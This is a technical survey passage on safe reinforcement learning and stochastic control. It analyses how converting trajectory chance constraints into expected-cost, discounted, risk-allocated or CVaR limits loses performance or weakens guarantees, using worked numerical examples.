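The inequality is loose because it counts every unsafe step, while the chance constraint counts every unsafe trajectory once. To find out how loose it is, we can split the average of N into clean and failed trajectories:

E[N] = P(N = 0) · 0 + P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1].

The last factor is the mean violation length m, the average number of unsafe steps in trajectories that have at least one. Hence

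E[N] = m · P(N ≥ 1),

and the condition E[N] ≤ δ is the same as

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ/m.

The conversion therefore cuts the allowed risk from δ to δ/m. Here m ranges from 1, when no failed run has more than one unsafe step, to T + 1, when every failed run is unsafe throughout. The three policies for the 100-step run in the first section all have E[N] = 1, but their mean violation lengths are 1, about 1.6 and 100, so their trajectory risks differ greatly.

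The length m depends partly on how the designer divides time into steps. Suppose a robot that strays into a hazard usually needs two seconds to get out. That is about two unsafe steps at one step per second and about 20 at ten steps per second. The limit E[N] ≤ δ therefore allows only a tenth as much risk at the faster rate, even if the robot, the hazard and the probability of entering it are the same.

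### Two routes

Suppose a robot chooses between two routes for a ten-step run. The short route earns 10, but with probability 0.2 the robot enters a hazard and spends 4 of the 10 steps there. The long route earns 0 and is always safe. The allowed risk is δ = 0.05, and the robot may choose a route at random at the start. If it takes the short route with probability w, its trajectory risk is 0.2w and its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.8w.

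The chance constraint requires 0.2w ≤ 0.05, so the robot can take the short route in 25% of runs, which gives a value of 2.5. The conversion requires 0.8w ≤ 0.05, which allows the short route in only 6.25% of runs and gives a value of 0.625. The performance loss is 1.875, or three quarters of the attainable value. Because m = 4, the robot's actual risk under the conversion is 1.25%, a quarter of what the designer was willing to accept.

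The loss does not always grow or shrink steadily with δ:

| Allowed risk δ | Best value under the chance constraint | Best value under E[N] ≤ δ | Performance loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gap between the two problems is largest at δ = 0.2, where the chance constraint first allows the robot to take the short route every time. Raising δ further improves only the converted problem's solution, and the gap closes at δ = 0.8.

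Since m is 4 here, the designer could recover the whole loss by raising the limit on E[N] from 0.05 to 0.2. This works only as long as m stays the same, and m depends on the policy. Suppose a third route earns 6 and passes through the hazard for a single step in 20% of runs. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy is to take the third route every time, and its trajectory risk is 20%, four times the allowed risk. The designer can safely raise the limit to δ times a lower bound on m that holds for every policy. For example, the bound is 3 if the robot can never get out of the hazard in less than three steps. For most systems, the only such bound a designer can prove is 1.

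### When the penalty ranks policies wrongly

With only the two original routes, the whole loss comes from a limit that is tighter than necessary. The conversion can also choose the wrong policy, and then no adjustment of the limit will help. With a price λ on each unsafe step, the designer maximises

V(π) − λE[N] = V(π) − λ · m · P(N ≥ 1).

The average penalty for a failed run is therefore λm, which differs between policies. A policy that fails rarely but stays unsafe for a long time can look worse than one that fails often but briefly.

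Schmid and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that have the same control cost over a short run. The "early" policy becomes unsafe at the first step with probability 0.1, and each failure incurs three penalties of λ. The "late" policy is unsafe only at the last step, with probability 0.2, so each failure incurs one. The expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the late policy has the lower expected total cost for every positive λ, although it fails twice as often.

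Suppose δ = 0.1, so that only the early policy meets the chance constraint. No limit on E[N] admits the early policy alone, because a limit of 0.3 or more admits both policies, a limit between 0.2 and 0.3 admits only the late one, and a lower limit admits neither. Raising λ does not help either, since a very large λ selects the policy with the fewest expected unsafe steps, which need not be the one with the lowest trajectory risk. Schmid and colleagues note an exception when some policy is perfectly safe. In that case both quantities can reach zero, and they reach it together.

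The ranking error also affects what the robot does after a violation. In the room, Schmid and colleagues compared their one-time penalty with the per-step penalty from Ono and colleagues' 2015 method. They adjusted each penalty until its policy was safe with probability 0.9, which required a one-time penalty of 12,645 and a per-step penalty of 8,205. Both policies then used the whole allowed risk, which removed the loss from an overly tight limit, but the average cost was still higher with the per-step penalty. Under that penalty, a robot that has strayed into the forbidden area leaves as fast as possible, even if the detour adds a lot to the cost, while the chance constraint gives it no reason to do so.

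A per-step penalty also penalizes late violations lightly. Schmid and colleagues simulated a fishery that aims to maximize its catch over 100 steps while keeping the fish stock above a critical level with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers, so a collapse at step 10 would incur about 90 penalties and a collapse at the last step only one. Under the per-step policy, catches were cautious for most of the period, and then overfishing crashed the stock near the end. Under the policy with a one-time penalty, fishing was more aggressive early on and took whatever remained when the risk of collapse was already high. Neither plan would appeal to a fisheries manager, and Schmid and colleagues do not claim that their exact solution is always more sensible. If the harm grows with the time spent in violation, a limit on E[N] may express the goal better than the chance constraint.

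To separate the two sources of loss, Schmid and colleagues plotted three curves of cost against safety. The first shows the exact solution. The second shows the policies from the per-step penalty with their true trajectory risk, so its distance from the first curve is the loss from wrong ranking. The third shows the same policies with E[N] as their risk, and the extra distance is the loss from the tight limit. They found both losses in a version of the room where the lowest-cost positions were unsafe.

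### Charging only for the first violation

Both losses disappear if the cost counts only the first unsafe step, because the expected cost then equals the trajectory risk. The violation flag makes this possible for any system.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used equivalent constructions. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) adds an absorbing state, which the system cannot leave. A run moves there after reaching a goal or error state, and the move costs 1 from an error state and 0 otherwise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses two unsafe states in sequence. The system passes through the first once, at a cost of 1, and then stays in the second at no cost. The total cost up to any step is therefore 1 if the run has failed by then and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of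 failure by that step.

These constructions end the useful part of the run at the first violation. This sets m to 1, but it also removes any reward that the robot would have earned afterwards:

V_end(π) = V(π) − E[reward after the first violation].

If a collision destroys the robot, it can earn no reward afterwards, so ending the run there does not change the objective. If the robot could have continued, ending the run can change which policy is best. Suppose the chance constraint allows a violation probability of δ = 0.2, and one route earns 10 on arrival but passes through a hazard in 20% of runs, while another is safe and earns 9. The risky route meets the constraint and is better if runs continue after a violation, but if they end there, its expected reward falls to 8 and the safe route is better.

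The effect reverses when the objective is a cost to be minimised. At every step, the robot in the room incurs a cost equal to its squared distance from the centre, which is 338 at the starting point. Ending the run avoids all later costs, so an early violation can give the lowest total cost. The constraint still limits how often this happens, but minimising the cost favours using the allowed risk to end high-cost runs rather than to find better routes.

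A designer can end the run at failure without changing the problem by giving a final reward equal to the highest ordinary reward obtainable from that state in the remaining steps. This works because the exact solution maximises only the ordinary reward once the flag is 1. Computing these final rewards requires a model.

For the delivery robot, Schmid and colleagues deliberately changed the objective so that only successful runs count. This also excludes any cost from before a violation, when nobody yet knew whether the run would succeed. They therefore add the accumulated cost to the state, and the algorithm counts it only at the end, if the run was safe.

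### Limits that are too loose

The bound P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] is informative about the trajectory risk only when the limit on E[N] is below 1. A robot that enters the hazard once in every run has a trajectory risk of 1 but still satisfies any limit of 1 or more.

A limit can be too loose and too strict at the same time. A trajectory contains at most T + 1 unsafe steps, so a policy with a trajectory risk of δ can have an expected number of unsafe steps as high as δ(T + 1). Only a limit at or above this level admits every policy that meets the chance constraint. Take a trajectory with 100 states, δ = 0.05 and a robot that can enter and leave a hazard at will:

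| Limit on E[N] | Highest trajectory risk it permits | Does it exclude some policy with a risk of 5% or less? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 5% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50% | Yes |
| 1 | 100% | Yes |
| 5 | 100% | No |

With a limit of 1, the designer accepts a robot that fails in every run but rejects one that stays in the hazard throughout 2% of its runs and never enters it in the rest. No limit in the table permits exactly the same policies as the chance constraint.

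Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism of discounted constraints in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*. They point out that a limit on the discounted sum of 0–1 costs does not guarantee that a self-driving car will stay on the road when the policy is deployed. They therefore add a filter that replaces actions that would make the risk of leaving the safe states too high.

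### Dividing the risk between steps

Control engineers often apply the union bound one step at a time. They divide the allowed risk δ into shares δ₀, …, δ_T that sum to at most δ, and require the state at step t to be unsafe with probability at most δₜ. These probabilities then sum to at most δ, so the joint constraint holds. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) credits this idea, called risk allocation, to Ono and Williams.

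The method is particularly convenient for linear-Gaussian systems, where the next state is a linear function of the present state and action plus Gaussian noise. The plan then determines the mean position μₜ, and with a fixed feedback rule the standard deviation σₜ is known in advance. The earlier formula for a single wall at position e therefore applies at every step:

μₜ + Φ⁻¹(1 − δₜ) σₜ ≤ e, for each t.

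The joint probability has become a separate safety margin for each step. The simplest choice is to give every step the same share. Celik, Abdulsamad and Peters (2019) do this in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics*, using linear models fitted to sampled runs.

Equal shares waste risk on steps that do not need it. Suppose δ = 0.05, the plan has 20 steps and σₜ is about 2.2 units throughout. Each step receives 0.0025, which requires a margin of 2.81 standard deviations, or about 6.3 units. If the robot comes near the wall at only one step, that step could receive almost all of the 0.05 and would need only the 3.7-unit margin calculated earlier. If the robot has to follow the wall for the entire run, every step needs some of the risk, and equal shares may be close to the best choice.

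Optimising the shares removes this waste, but not the conservatism of the union bound. With a single wall, suitable shares exist exactly when the step probabilities sum to at most δ. This is the condition E[N] ≤ δ, so optimised allocation is the same as the basic conversion, and equal allocation is stricter. With several walls, engineers usually divide the risk between walls as well as steps. A robot beyond two walls at the same step is then counted twice, which makes the condition stricter.

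Ono and Williams's algorithm, iterative risk allocation, starts with fixed shares and finds the best plan for them. It then computes how much of its share each constraint uses and moves some of the unused risk to the constraints that limit the plan. The previous plan still meets the new limits, so the next plan can't be worse. The algorithm needs a first plan that satisfies every limit. The 2018 motion-planning paper therefore gives the unused risk to constraints that the current plan violates, which helps find such a plan.

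*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compared equal and iterative risk allocation for a vehicle moving between boundaries, with a total allowed risk of 3%. The true risk was far below 3% with equal shares and very close to it with iterative allocation. These figures show how much of the allowed risk went unused, not how much performance was lost. Because Gaussian tails are thin, a tenfold cut in δₜ from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the margin only from 1.64 to 2.58 standard deviations. The extra distance may be negligible in an open field, but it can close off a narrow gap.

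Sometimes a designer can improve the shares without optimising them. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, a robot only has to be on the outer side of one of its four edges. The optimiser selects an edge at each step and switches off the constraints for the others. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) points out that the switched-off constraints need no share of the risk. If the designer had divided a step's risk equally between the four edges, the active edge can have all of it, which is four times its original share.

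How much risk remains unused depends on how violations are related. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) measures the unused risk as the allowed risk minus the true risk. If no run can violate two constraints, the difference is zero. If n constraints have equal shares of the allowed risk δ and are always violated together, the true risk is δ/n. If violations are independent, the difference is of order δ², and for δ = 0.01 it is at most about 0.00005. The paper concludes that the conservatism is very small in most practical cases, because users typically choose a risk below 1%.

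That conclusion is too optimistic for systems that stay unsafe once they have failed. In the two-route example, m is 4 however small δ is, so three quarters of the allowed risk goes unused. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023), which used risk allocation as a baseline for drones and cars, points out that the union bound ignores correlations and becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. Smaller time steps make neighbouring positions more alike, so more of the violations the bound counts belong to the same excursion.

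For Gaussian noise, Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019) avoid summing over the constraints in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*. They change coordinates so that the random components become independent, then choose an interval for each component so that all the original constraints hold whenever every component is inside its interval. Because the components are independent, the probability that they are all inside is the product of their individual probabilities, and they require this product to be at least 1 − δ. The method is still conservative, since a state can be safe when a component is outside its interval, but it was less conservative than the union bound in their two control examples.

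Equal allocation remains in use because it is simple. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) divides the risk equally over all steps and constraints, but notes that a two-step procedure could optimise the shares together with the controller. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, object that such procedures fix one while optimising the other and may not converge even to a local optimum. Optimising both at once is difficult because the margin is the product of σₜ, which depends on the feedback rule, and a function of the risk share.

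Barbosa and Löfberg avoid this product by preparing 125 feedback rules in advance and letting the optimiser choose one along with the shares. They also replace Φ⁻¹ with conservative approximations that standard software can handle. In their example, a vehicle has to reach a target area without leaving a permitted region, and it plans ten steps ahead with a total risk of at most 0.15. Equal shares would give each step a risk of 0.015 and require a margin of 2.17 standard deviations, while a step that received 0.10 would need only 1.28. The objective also penalises the risk used. In a scenario with an obstacle, a small penalty led to short trajectories close to it, and a penalty ten times as large led to longer detours.

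The fastest version of their method took 0.35 seconds on average to compute a plan in the scenario with the obstacle, while trying all 125 feedback rules separately took 224 seconds. Barbosa and Löfberg did not run the example with equal shares, so the performance gain from optimising the shares is unknown. The limit of 0.15 applies to each ten-step plan, and the vehicle makes a new plan at every step, so its risk over the whole journey can be higher.

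## Adding a discount factor

The limit on E[N] gives every unsafe step the same weight. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms instead multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, so they limit the discounted number of unsafe steps,

D = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ ∉ S_safe} ] = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ ∉ S_safe),

where the sum often continues past T to infinity. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts 0.37 and one at step 500 less than 0.007, although either makes the run a failure under the joint constraint. A limit on D can therefore be far too loose for late violations, and a designer who corrects for this makes it too strict for early ones.

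### Why algorithms discount safety costs

When a system runs indefinitely, the expected number of unsafe steps is often infinite, but D never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Discounting also ensures that the equations used by a learning algorithm have a single solution. The algorithm estimates the future cost W of a state as the current cost plus the future cost of the next state. For a robot that is permanently and safely parked, the undiscounted equation is W = 0 + W, which every number satisfies. With discounting, it becomes W = 0 + γW, which only W = 0 satisfies. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this kind of uniqueness for a discounted measure of whether a system reaches a target region without a violation on the way.

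There is also a practical reason to discount. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) trained robots under a safety constraint and found that combining γ < 1 with a smoothed safety cost gave better results.

Some designers discount because they care more about the near future. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) limits the discounted sum of violation probabilities for its own sake, and *Stochastic MPC with Dynamic Feedback Gain Selection and Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2020) describes γ as setting the priority of immediate violations over distant ones. The 2018 paper's example uses γ = 0.9 and a limit of 3.5. This limit does not bound the trajectory risk, because a system that was unsafe at each of its first four steps in every run could still meet it. In the simulation, the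 discounted sum was about 0.83, far below the limit.

A limit on D does bound the risk over a run of random length. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability γ and otherwise ends, regardless of what the robot does. The run then reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so D is the expected number of unsafe steps before it ends, and if D ≤ δ, the probability of any unsafe step in that time is at most δ. With γ = 0.99, such a run lasts 100 steps on average, and only 0.66% of runs reach step 500. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this reading to connect finite and discounted problems. Its formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ because it weights each step by the probability that the run ends there, not the probability that the run reaches it. The factor doesn't affect which policy earns the most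 reward, but in a safety limit it would cause a hundredfold error at γ = 0.99.

### The limit that guarantees safety up to step T

Up to step T, every weight γᵗ is at least γᵀ. Dividing D by γᵀ therefore gives at least the undiscounted count, and with the union bound

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ D / γᵀ.

The joint constraint holds whenever D ≤ γᵀδ. Paternain and colleagues prove the same result in terms of discounted safe time, which must be at least 1/(1 − γ) − γᵀδ. The guarantee only covers steps up to T, even if D also counts later violations.

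For an allowed risk of 5%, the corrected limit and the effect of leaving the correction out are as follows:

| γ | T | Safe limit on D (γᵀδ) | Highest trajectory risk if the limit stays at 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.8% | 13.7% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.033% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 13.6% |

The top and bottom rows nearly agree because γᵀ is close to e^(−T(1−γ)), so the correction depends mainly on the product T(1 − γ).

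The corrected limit can be almost impossible to meet. Suppose noise makes a robot unsafe with probability p at every step, independently of earlier steps and of the robot's actions. For T = 1,000, the undiscounted conversion allows p up to about 0.005%. With γ = 0.99, D is about 100p, so p must be below about 0.000002%, which is about 2,300 times lower. Paternain and colleagues guarantee that a solution exists if some policy has a risk of at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ over an infinite run. That bound is 0.018% even for T = 100, and no policy can meet it if noise can always push the robot out of the safe set. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the converted problem may still have a solution.

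The performance lost to the correction depends on when violations happen. Suppose the earlier choice, between a safe route that earns 0 and a risky one that earns 10 but fails in 20% of runs, now has T = 100, γ = 0.99 and violations that last a single step. With δ = 5%, the chance constraint still allows the risky route in 25% of runs, for a value of 2.5. If the hazard is at step 100, the corrected limit also allows 25%, so no performance is lost. If the hazard is at step 0, the violation has its full weight, the limit allows the risky route in only 9.2% of runs, and the value falls to 0.92.

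### Leaving the limit at δ

If the designer keeps the limit at δ, the trajectory risk can reach δ/γᵀ (or 100%, if that is lower). With the hazard at step 100, the robot could take the risky route in 68% of runs, which would raise its value to 6.8, above the true optimum of 2.5, but also raise its risk to 13.7%. When T is 299 or more, a robot that violates the constraint at the last step of every run still meets D ≤ 0.05.

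With a discount factor γ, any unused allowance grows. If an allowance of ε remains at some step and the violation probability at that step is P, the allowance for the rest of the run, measured from the next step, is (ε − P)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and P = 0, the allowance grows by about 1% per step. The 2018 predictive controller carries an allowance forward in this way, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* notes that the allowance's expected value can increase or decrease over time.

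Discounting also rewards policies that delay violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, postponing a violation by 69 steps halves its discounted cost without making it any less likely. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, 69 steps is about 1.4 seconds.

Charging only for the first violation does not help, because a first violation at step τ then costs γ^τ instead of 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* proves that a limit of δ on this cost is equivalent to

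(1 − γ) Σₕ γʰ P(safe through step h) ≥ 1 − δ, with the sum over h = 0, 1, 2, …

The discounted constraint is a chance constraint averaged over horizons, with most of the weight on short ones. For a robot that always fails at step 500, the left side is 99.3% when γ = 0.99, so the robot satisfies the constraint at δ = 5%.

### An allowance at every step

Mestres and colleagues build the risk limit into the cost itself. In an appendix, they charge 1 − δ/(T + 1) in an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) in a safe one, and require the expected discounted sum up to step T to be at most zero. Each step therefore brings an allowance of δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the allowances add up to δ and the condition is the familiar E[N] ≤ δ. With discounting, it becomes

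D ≤ δ(1 − γᵀ⁺¹) / ((T + 1)(1 − γ)).

For γ = 0.99, T = 100 and δ = 5%, the limit is about 3.2%, which is above the safe 1.8%. Mestres and colleagues prove that the trajectory risk is at most κδ, where

κ = (1/(T + 1)) Σₖ γ⁻ᵏ, with the sum over k = 0, …, T.

Here κ is about 1.72, so the guarantee weakens from 5% to about 8.6%. They bound the excess risk, δ(κ − 1), by δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ), and describe it as of order δT(1 − γ). That description is accurate when γ is close enough to 1 for the given T. At T = 500, with γ still 0.99, κ is about 30 and the bound on the risk exceeds 100%.

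To restore the exact guarantee, they replace δ/(T + 1) with

δγᵀ(1 − γ) / (1 − γᵀ⁺¹).

At T = 100, this cuts the allowance per step from 0.050% to 0.029%. The discounted allowances then add up to γᵀδ, the same safe limit as before.

If the probability of being unsafe is the same at every step, the uncorrected version is again equivalent to E[N] ≤ δ, because discounting shrinks the violations and the allowances in the same proportion. The risk of 8.6% arises when all the violations come at step T. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) explicitly assumes evenly spread violations when it converts a permitted rate of unsafe steps into a discounted limit. With γ = 0.99, a rate of 10% becomes a limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. If violations cluster late in the run, the actual rate can exceed the permitted 10%.

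In their robot experiments, Mestres and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and ten-second episodes with 50 or 100 decisions per second, so T was roughly 500 or 1,000. With their δ of 10% or 5%, the bound κδ is above 1, so it gives no information about the trained policies. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured. One likely reason is that their training procedure collects segments of 24 or 32 steps and averages the discounted cost from each step to the end of its segment, instead of discounting from the start of the episode. A violation's weight then depends mostly on its place in the segment, which brings the estimated constraint closer to the undiscounted one.

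### Is a large enough γ sufficient?

Shen and colleagues claim that a discounted limit can be conservative without any correction to δ. They give the safety cost its own discount factor, written γ_c here, and require

H(s) = E[ Σₜ γ_cᵗ · 1{sₜ ∉ S_safe} | s₀ = s ] ≤ δ, with the sum over t = 1, 2, …,

from every safe state s. Their fifth theorem states that for large enough γ_c and small enough T, this implies a risk of at most δ over the next T steps from every safe state.

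The proof starts from the union bound, so it needs H(s) to be at least the undiscounted number of unsafe steps expected in the next T. Written out, the requirement is

Σ γ_cᵗ P(sₜ ∉ S_safe), over t > T ≥ Σ (1 − γ_cᵗ) P(sₜ ∉ S_safe), over t = 1, …, T,

for every policy under consideration and every safe starting state. The discounted violations after step T have to make up for what discounting removes before then. Shen and colleagues argue that raising γ_c and lowering T increases the left side and reduces the right side until the inequality holds. This assumes that the left side is positive, which they assert without proof.

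The inequality fails for a policy whose only violation occurs at step T, with probability p. The left side is zero and the right side is (1 − γ_cᵀ)p, which is positive for every γ_c below 1, even when T = 1.

This alone does not refute the theorem, because the limit on H must also hold just before the violation, but a slightly changed example does. Suppose a robot next to a hazard enters it on the next step with probability δ/γ_c and otherwise goes to a docking station, where it is permanently safe. If it enters the hazard, it goes to the docking station afterwards. H equals δ next to the hazard and is lower at every earlier state, so the limit holds from every safe state. However, the risk from the state next to the hazard is δ/γ_c, which is above δ for every T.

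With δ = 5% and γ_c = 0.99, that risk is 5.05%, an excess few designers would worry about. The excess can be much larger over long runs. If the robot instead has a 0.053% chance of a violation at each step and docks after the first one, H is still about 5% from every state before docking. The robot's risk of a violation is then 5.2% over 100 steps and 23% over 500.

The argument does work for systems that keep violating the constraint. If the probability of being unsafe is p at every step forever, H is pγ_c/(1 − γ_c) and the expected count over T steps is pT. The conversion is then conservative when T ≤ γ_c/(1 − γ_c), which is 99 steps for γ_c = 0.99.

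Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that suitable values of γ_c exist and give no explicit way to choose one for a given T. They recommend a value close to 1. But for a system with steady violations, if the sum runs to infinity, raising γ_c from 0.99 to 0.999 increases H from 99p to 999p. This makes the limit about ten times stricter even if the task still lasts only 99 steps. They also cite their benchmark runs, in which the violation probability rose with T, as support for the theorem. But a longer run is always at least as likely to contain a violation as a shorter one, so the same pattern would appear even if the theorem were false.

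Their training algorithms apply the limit only on average over the starting states. They don't enforce it at the states in between, so the risk can again reach δ/γ_cᵀ. This matters less for short tasks. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) uses an expected-cost limit to keep sepsis-treatment policies within the range of recorded patient data with high probability over a finite horizon. The records cover up to 72 hours in four-hour intervals, or 18 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risk over those steps under an uncorrected limit could exceed δ by at most about 20%.

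### Discounting the reward but not the safety cost

Discounting the reward does not weaken the safety guarantee, because the same policies meet the chance constraint. It does change V(π), and so may change which policy is best. Mestres and colleagues include in their framework a problem with a discounted reward and an undiscounted joint constraint. Lu and Yi use the same γ for the reward and for the cost inside their chance constraint. Measuring the performance loss V* − V̂ requires the same reward discount in the original and converted problems. Otherwise, the difference also includes the effect of changing the objective.

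The most direct fix is to set γ_c = 1 and stop the sum at T, as Schmid and colleagues do with the violation flag. The learner's equations still have a single solution, because the values at step T are known and determine all the earlier ones, but its estimates must now depend on the number of steps left.

If the algorithm needs discounting, the designer can give the safety cost a separate factor close to 1. γ_cᵀ stays above 0.9 only if 1 − γ_c is at most about 0.1/T. For T = 1,000, γ_c = 0.9999 gives a safe limit of 4.5%, compared with 0.0002% for γ_c = 0.99. The sum should still stop at T so that later violations do not count toward the limit.

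Separate discount factors for rewards and costs are easy to use in learning algorithms that already estimate the two separately. They complicate the linear program for constrained MDPs, which uses one set of discounted visit frequencies for both. If the horizon is finite, the program can instead use separate visit frequencies for each step, but this multiplies the number of unknowns by T + 1.

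## Converting a limit on total cost

A cost-threshold constraint, P(C > d) ≤ δ, limits the probability that a total cost C exceeds a threshold d. Here C is a quantity that varies in size, such as the energy drawn from a battery, rather than a count of unsafe steps. Adding the remaining budget to the state gives an exact solution, but the tables needed to compute it quickly become very large. The usual alternative is to limit the average of C, or of some function of C. The performance lost depends partly on what the designer knows about the distribution of C.

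### Bounds from a single inequality

The probability of exceeding the limit is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at C = d. Any function that lies above this one has an average at least as high. Let ψ be a function that is never negative and is at least 1 for every positive argument. Then, for any scale u > 0,

P(C > d) ≤ E[ ψ((C − d)/u) ],

and keeping the right side at or below δ guarantees the chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, developed this idea into a general method, and the lecture slides Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization* use it to derive several classical bounds.

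The simplest choice is a straight line, ψ(z) = 1 + z, with u = d. The right side is then E[C]/d, and the condition becomes

E[C] ≤ δd.

This is Markov's inequality. It requires a nonnegative cost, because otherwise the line can fall below zero. The designer only has to know the mean, but the bound does not depend on how much the cost varies. With d = 10 and δ = 5%, the mean must be at most 0.5. A robot that uses exactly 9 units in every run never exceeds the limit, but its mean is 18 times the allowed value.

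Squaring the line gives ψ(z) = (1 + z)², whose average depends on both the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of C. If μ is below d, the best scale is u = (d − μ) + σ²/(d − μ), and the bound is

P(C > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²).

Requiring this to be at most δ and rearranging gives

μ + √((1 − δ)/δ) · σ ≤ d.

This is Cantelli's inequality, also called the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It holds for negative costs too. For δ = 5%, the mean has to stay 4.36 standard deviations below the limit.

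The exponential function ψ(z) = eᶻ gives the Chernoff bound. After taking logarithms, the condition is

u · log E[e^(C/u)] + u · log(1/δ) ≤ d.

If C is Gaussian, the best u turns this into μ + σ√(2 log(1/δ)) ≤ d, so the margin for δ = 5% is 2.45 standard deviations. The exponential weights large overruns heavily, and for some heavy-tailed distributions its average is infinite for every u > 0.

Its main advantage is that the exponential of a sum is a product. When C is a sum of independent terms, the designer can calculate the average for each term separately. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the resulting conversion the Bernstein approximation. The costs at successive steps of an MDP are usually not independent, but the product form still helps. For a fixed Markov policy, let Mₜ(s) be the average of the exponential of the remaining cost divided by u. Then

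Mₜ(s) = E[ e^(c(sₜ, aₜ)/u) · Mₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s ],

with M equal to 1 after the last step. One can therefore check a policy without recording how much cost it has already accumulated. Finding the policy with the highest reward under this limit is harder, because the best action may still depend on the accumulated cost.

### Conditional value at risk

The straight line is wasteful at low costs, where it can become negative and Markov's inequality fails. Cutting it off at zero gives ψ(z) = max(1 + z, 0), and the condition becomes

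E[ max(C − d + u, 0) ] ≤ δu.

Now write ν for d − u and divide by δ. The condition is then

ν + (1/δ) · E[ max(C − ν, 0) ] ≤ d.

The minimum of the left side over ν is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of C. For a continuous distribution, it equals the average cost in the worst fraction δ of runs. With 1,000 equally likely runs and δ = 5%, this is the average of the 50 highest costs. The minimizing ν is the value at risk, which is the cost at which this worst fraction begins. Requiring CVaR ≤ d is conservative because if the worst 5% of runs cost at most d on average, the lowest of their costs cannot exceed d.

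Nemirovski and Shapiro proved that CVaR is the tightest of these conversions when ψ is convex, non-negative and non-decreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and higher values for positive z. A convex function lies above its tangent, so if ψ has slope a at zero, then ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az. Since ψ is also non-negative, ψ(z) ≥ max(1 + az, 0). Changing the scale u absorbs the factor a, leaving the CVaR function max(1 + z, 0). So once u is chosen optimally, no other function of this kind gives a smaller upper bound on the risk. The same argument covers the squared line, although that function decreases for some z.

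The chance constraint itself limits the average of a function that jumps and is not convex, so the result doesn't make CVaR the tightest of all conservative conversions. Convexity matters most when the designer chooses a fixed plan and the cost is a convex function of that plan, because standard software can then find the optimum. It is less useful for mixed policies, because the probability of exceeding d is already linear in the mixing weights, while a CVaR limit can make the feasible set non-convex.

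Suppose d = 10 and δ = 5%. One policy always costs 10. Another costs 20 in 2.5% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both have a CVaR of 10. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between them, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1.25% that cost 20 and another 3.75% that cost 10, so the CVaR rises to 12.5. The mixture violates the CVaR limit, although its cost exceeds 10 in only 1.25% of runs.

A CVaR constraint can also reject a policy because its overruns are large, even if they are rare. A policy with a total cost of 1,000 in 1% of runs and zero otherwise has a CVaR of 200, but it easily meets the chance constraint. This strictness is useful only if larger overruns do more damage.

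### The same limit under each conversion

To compare the conversions, let σ = 1, d = 10 and δ = 5%, and suppose that C is Gaussian wherever a bound requires more than its mean and standard deviation:

| Conversion | What the designer uses | Highest permitted mean | True risk at that mean if C is Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact Gaussian formula | The Gaussian distribution | 8.36 | 5% |
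| CVaR | The upper tail of the distribution | 7.94 | 2.0% |
| Chernoff | The average of e^(C/u) | 7.55 | 0.7% |
| Cantelli | Mean and standard deviation | 5.64 | 0.0007% |
| Markov | Mean, and C ≥ 0 | 0.5 | Does not apply |

The last entry is missing because a Gaussian cost with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 would often be negative.

If a robot earns one unit of reward for each unit of energy it uses, and σ stays at 1, its expected reward equals the permitted mean. The performance loss is then about 5% with CVaR, 10% with Chernoff, 32% with Cantelli and 94% with Markov.

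Cantelli's large margin is necessary if the designer knows only the mean and the standard deviation. A cost that is just over 10 in one run out of 17 and about 5.75 in the others has a mean of 6, slightly above the permitted 5.64, and a standard deviation of about 1. It exceeds the limit in 5.9% of runs. The margin is larger than necessary only if the designer can rule out such distributions.

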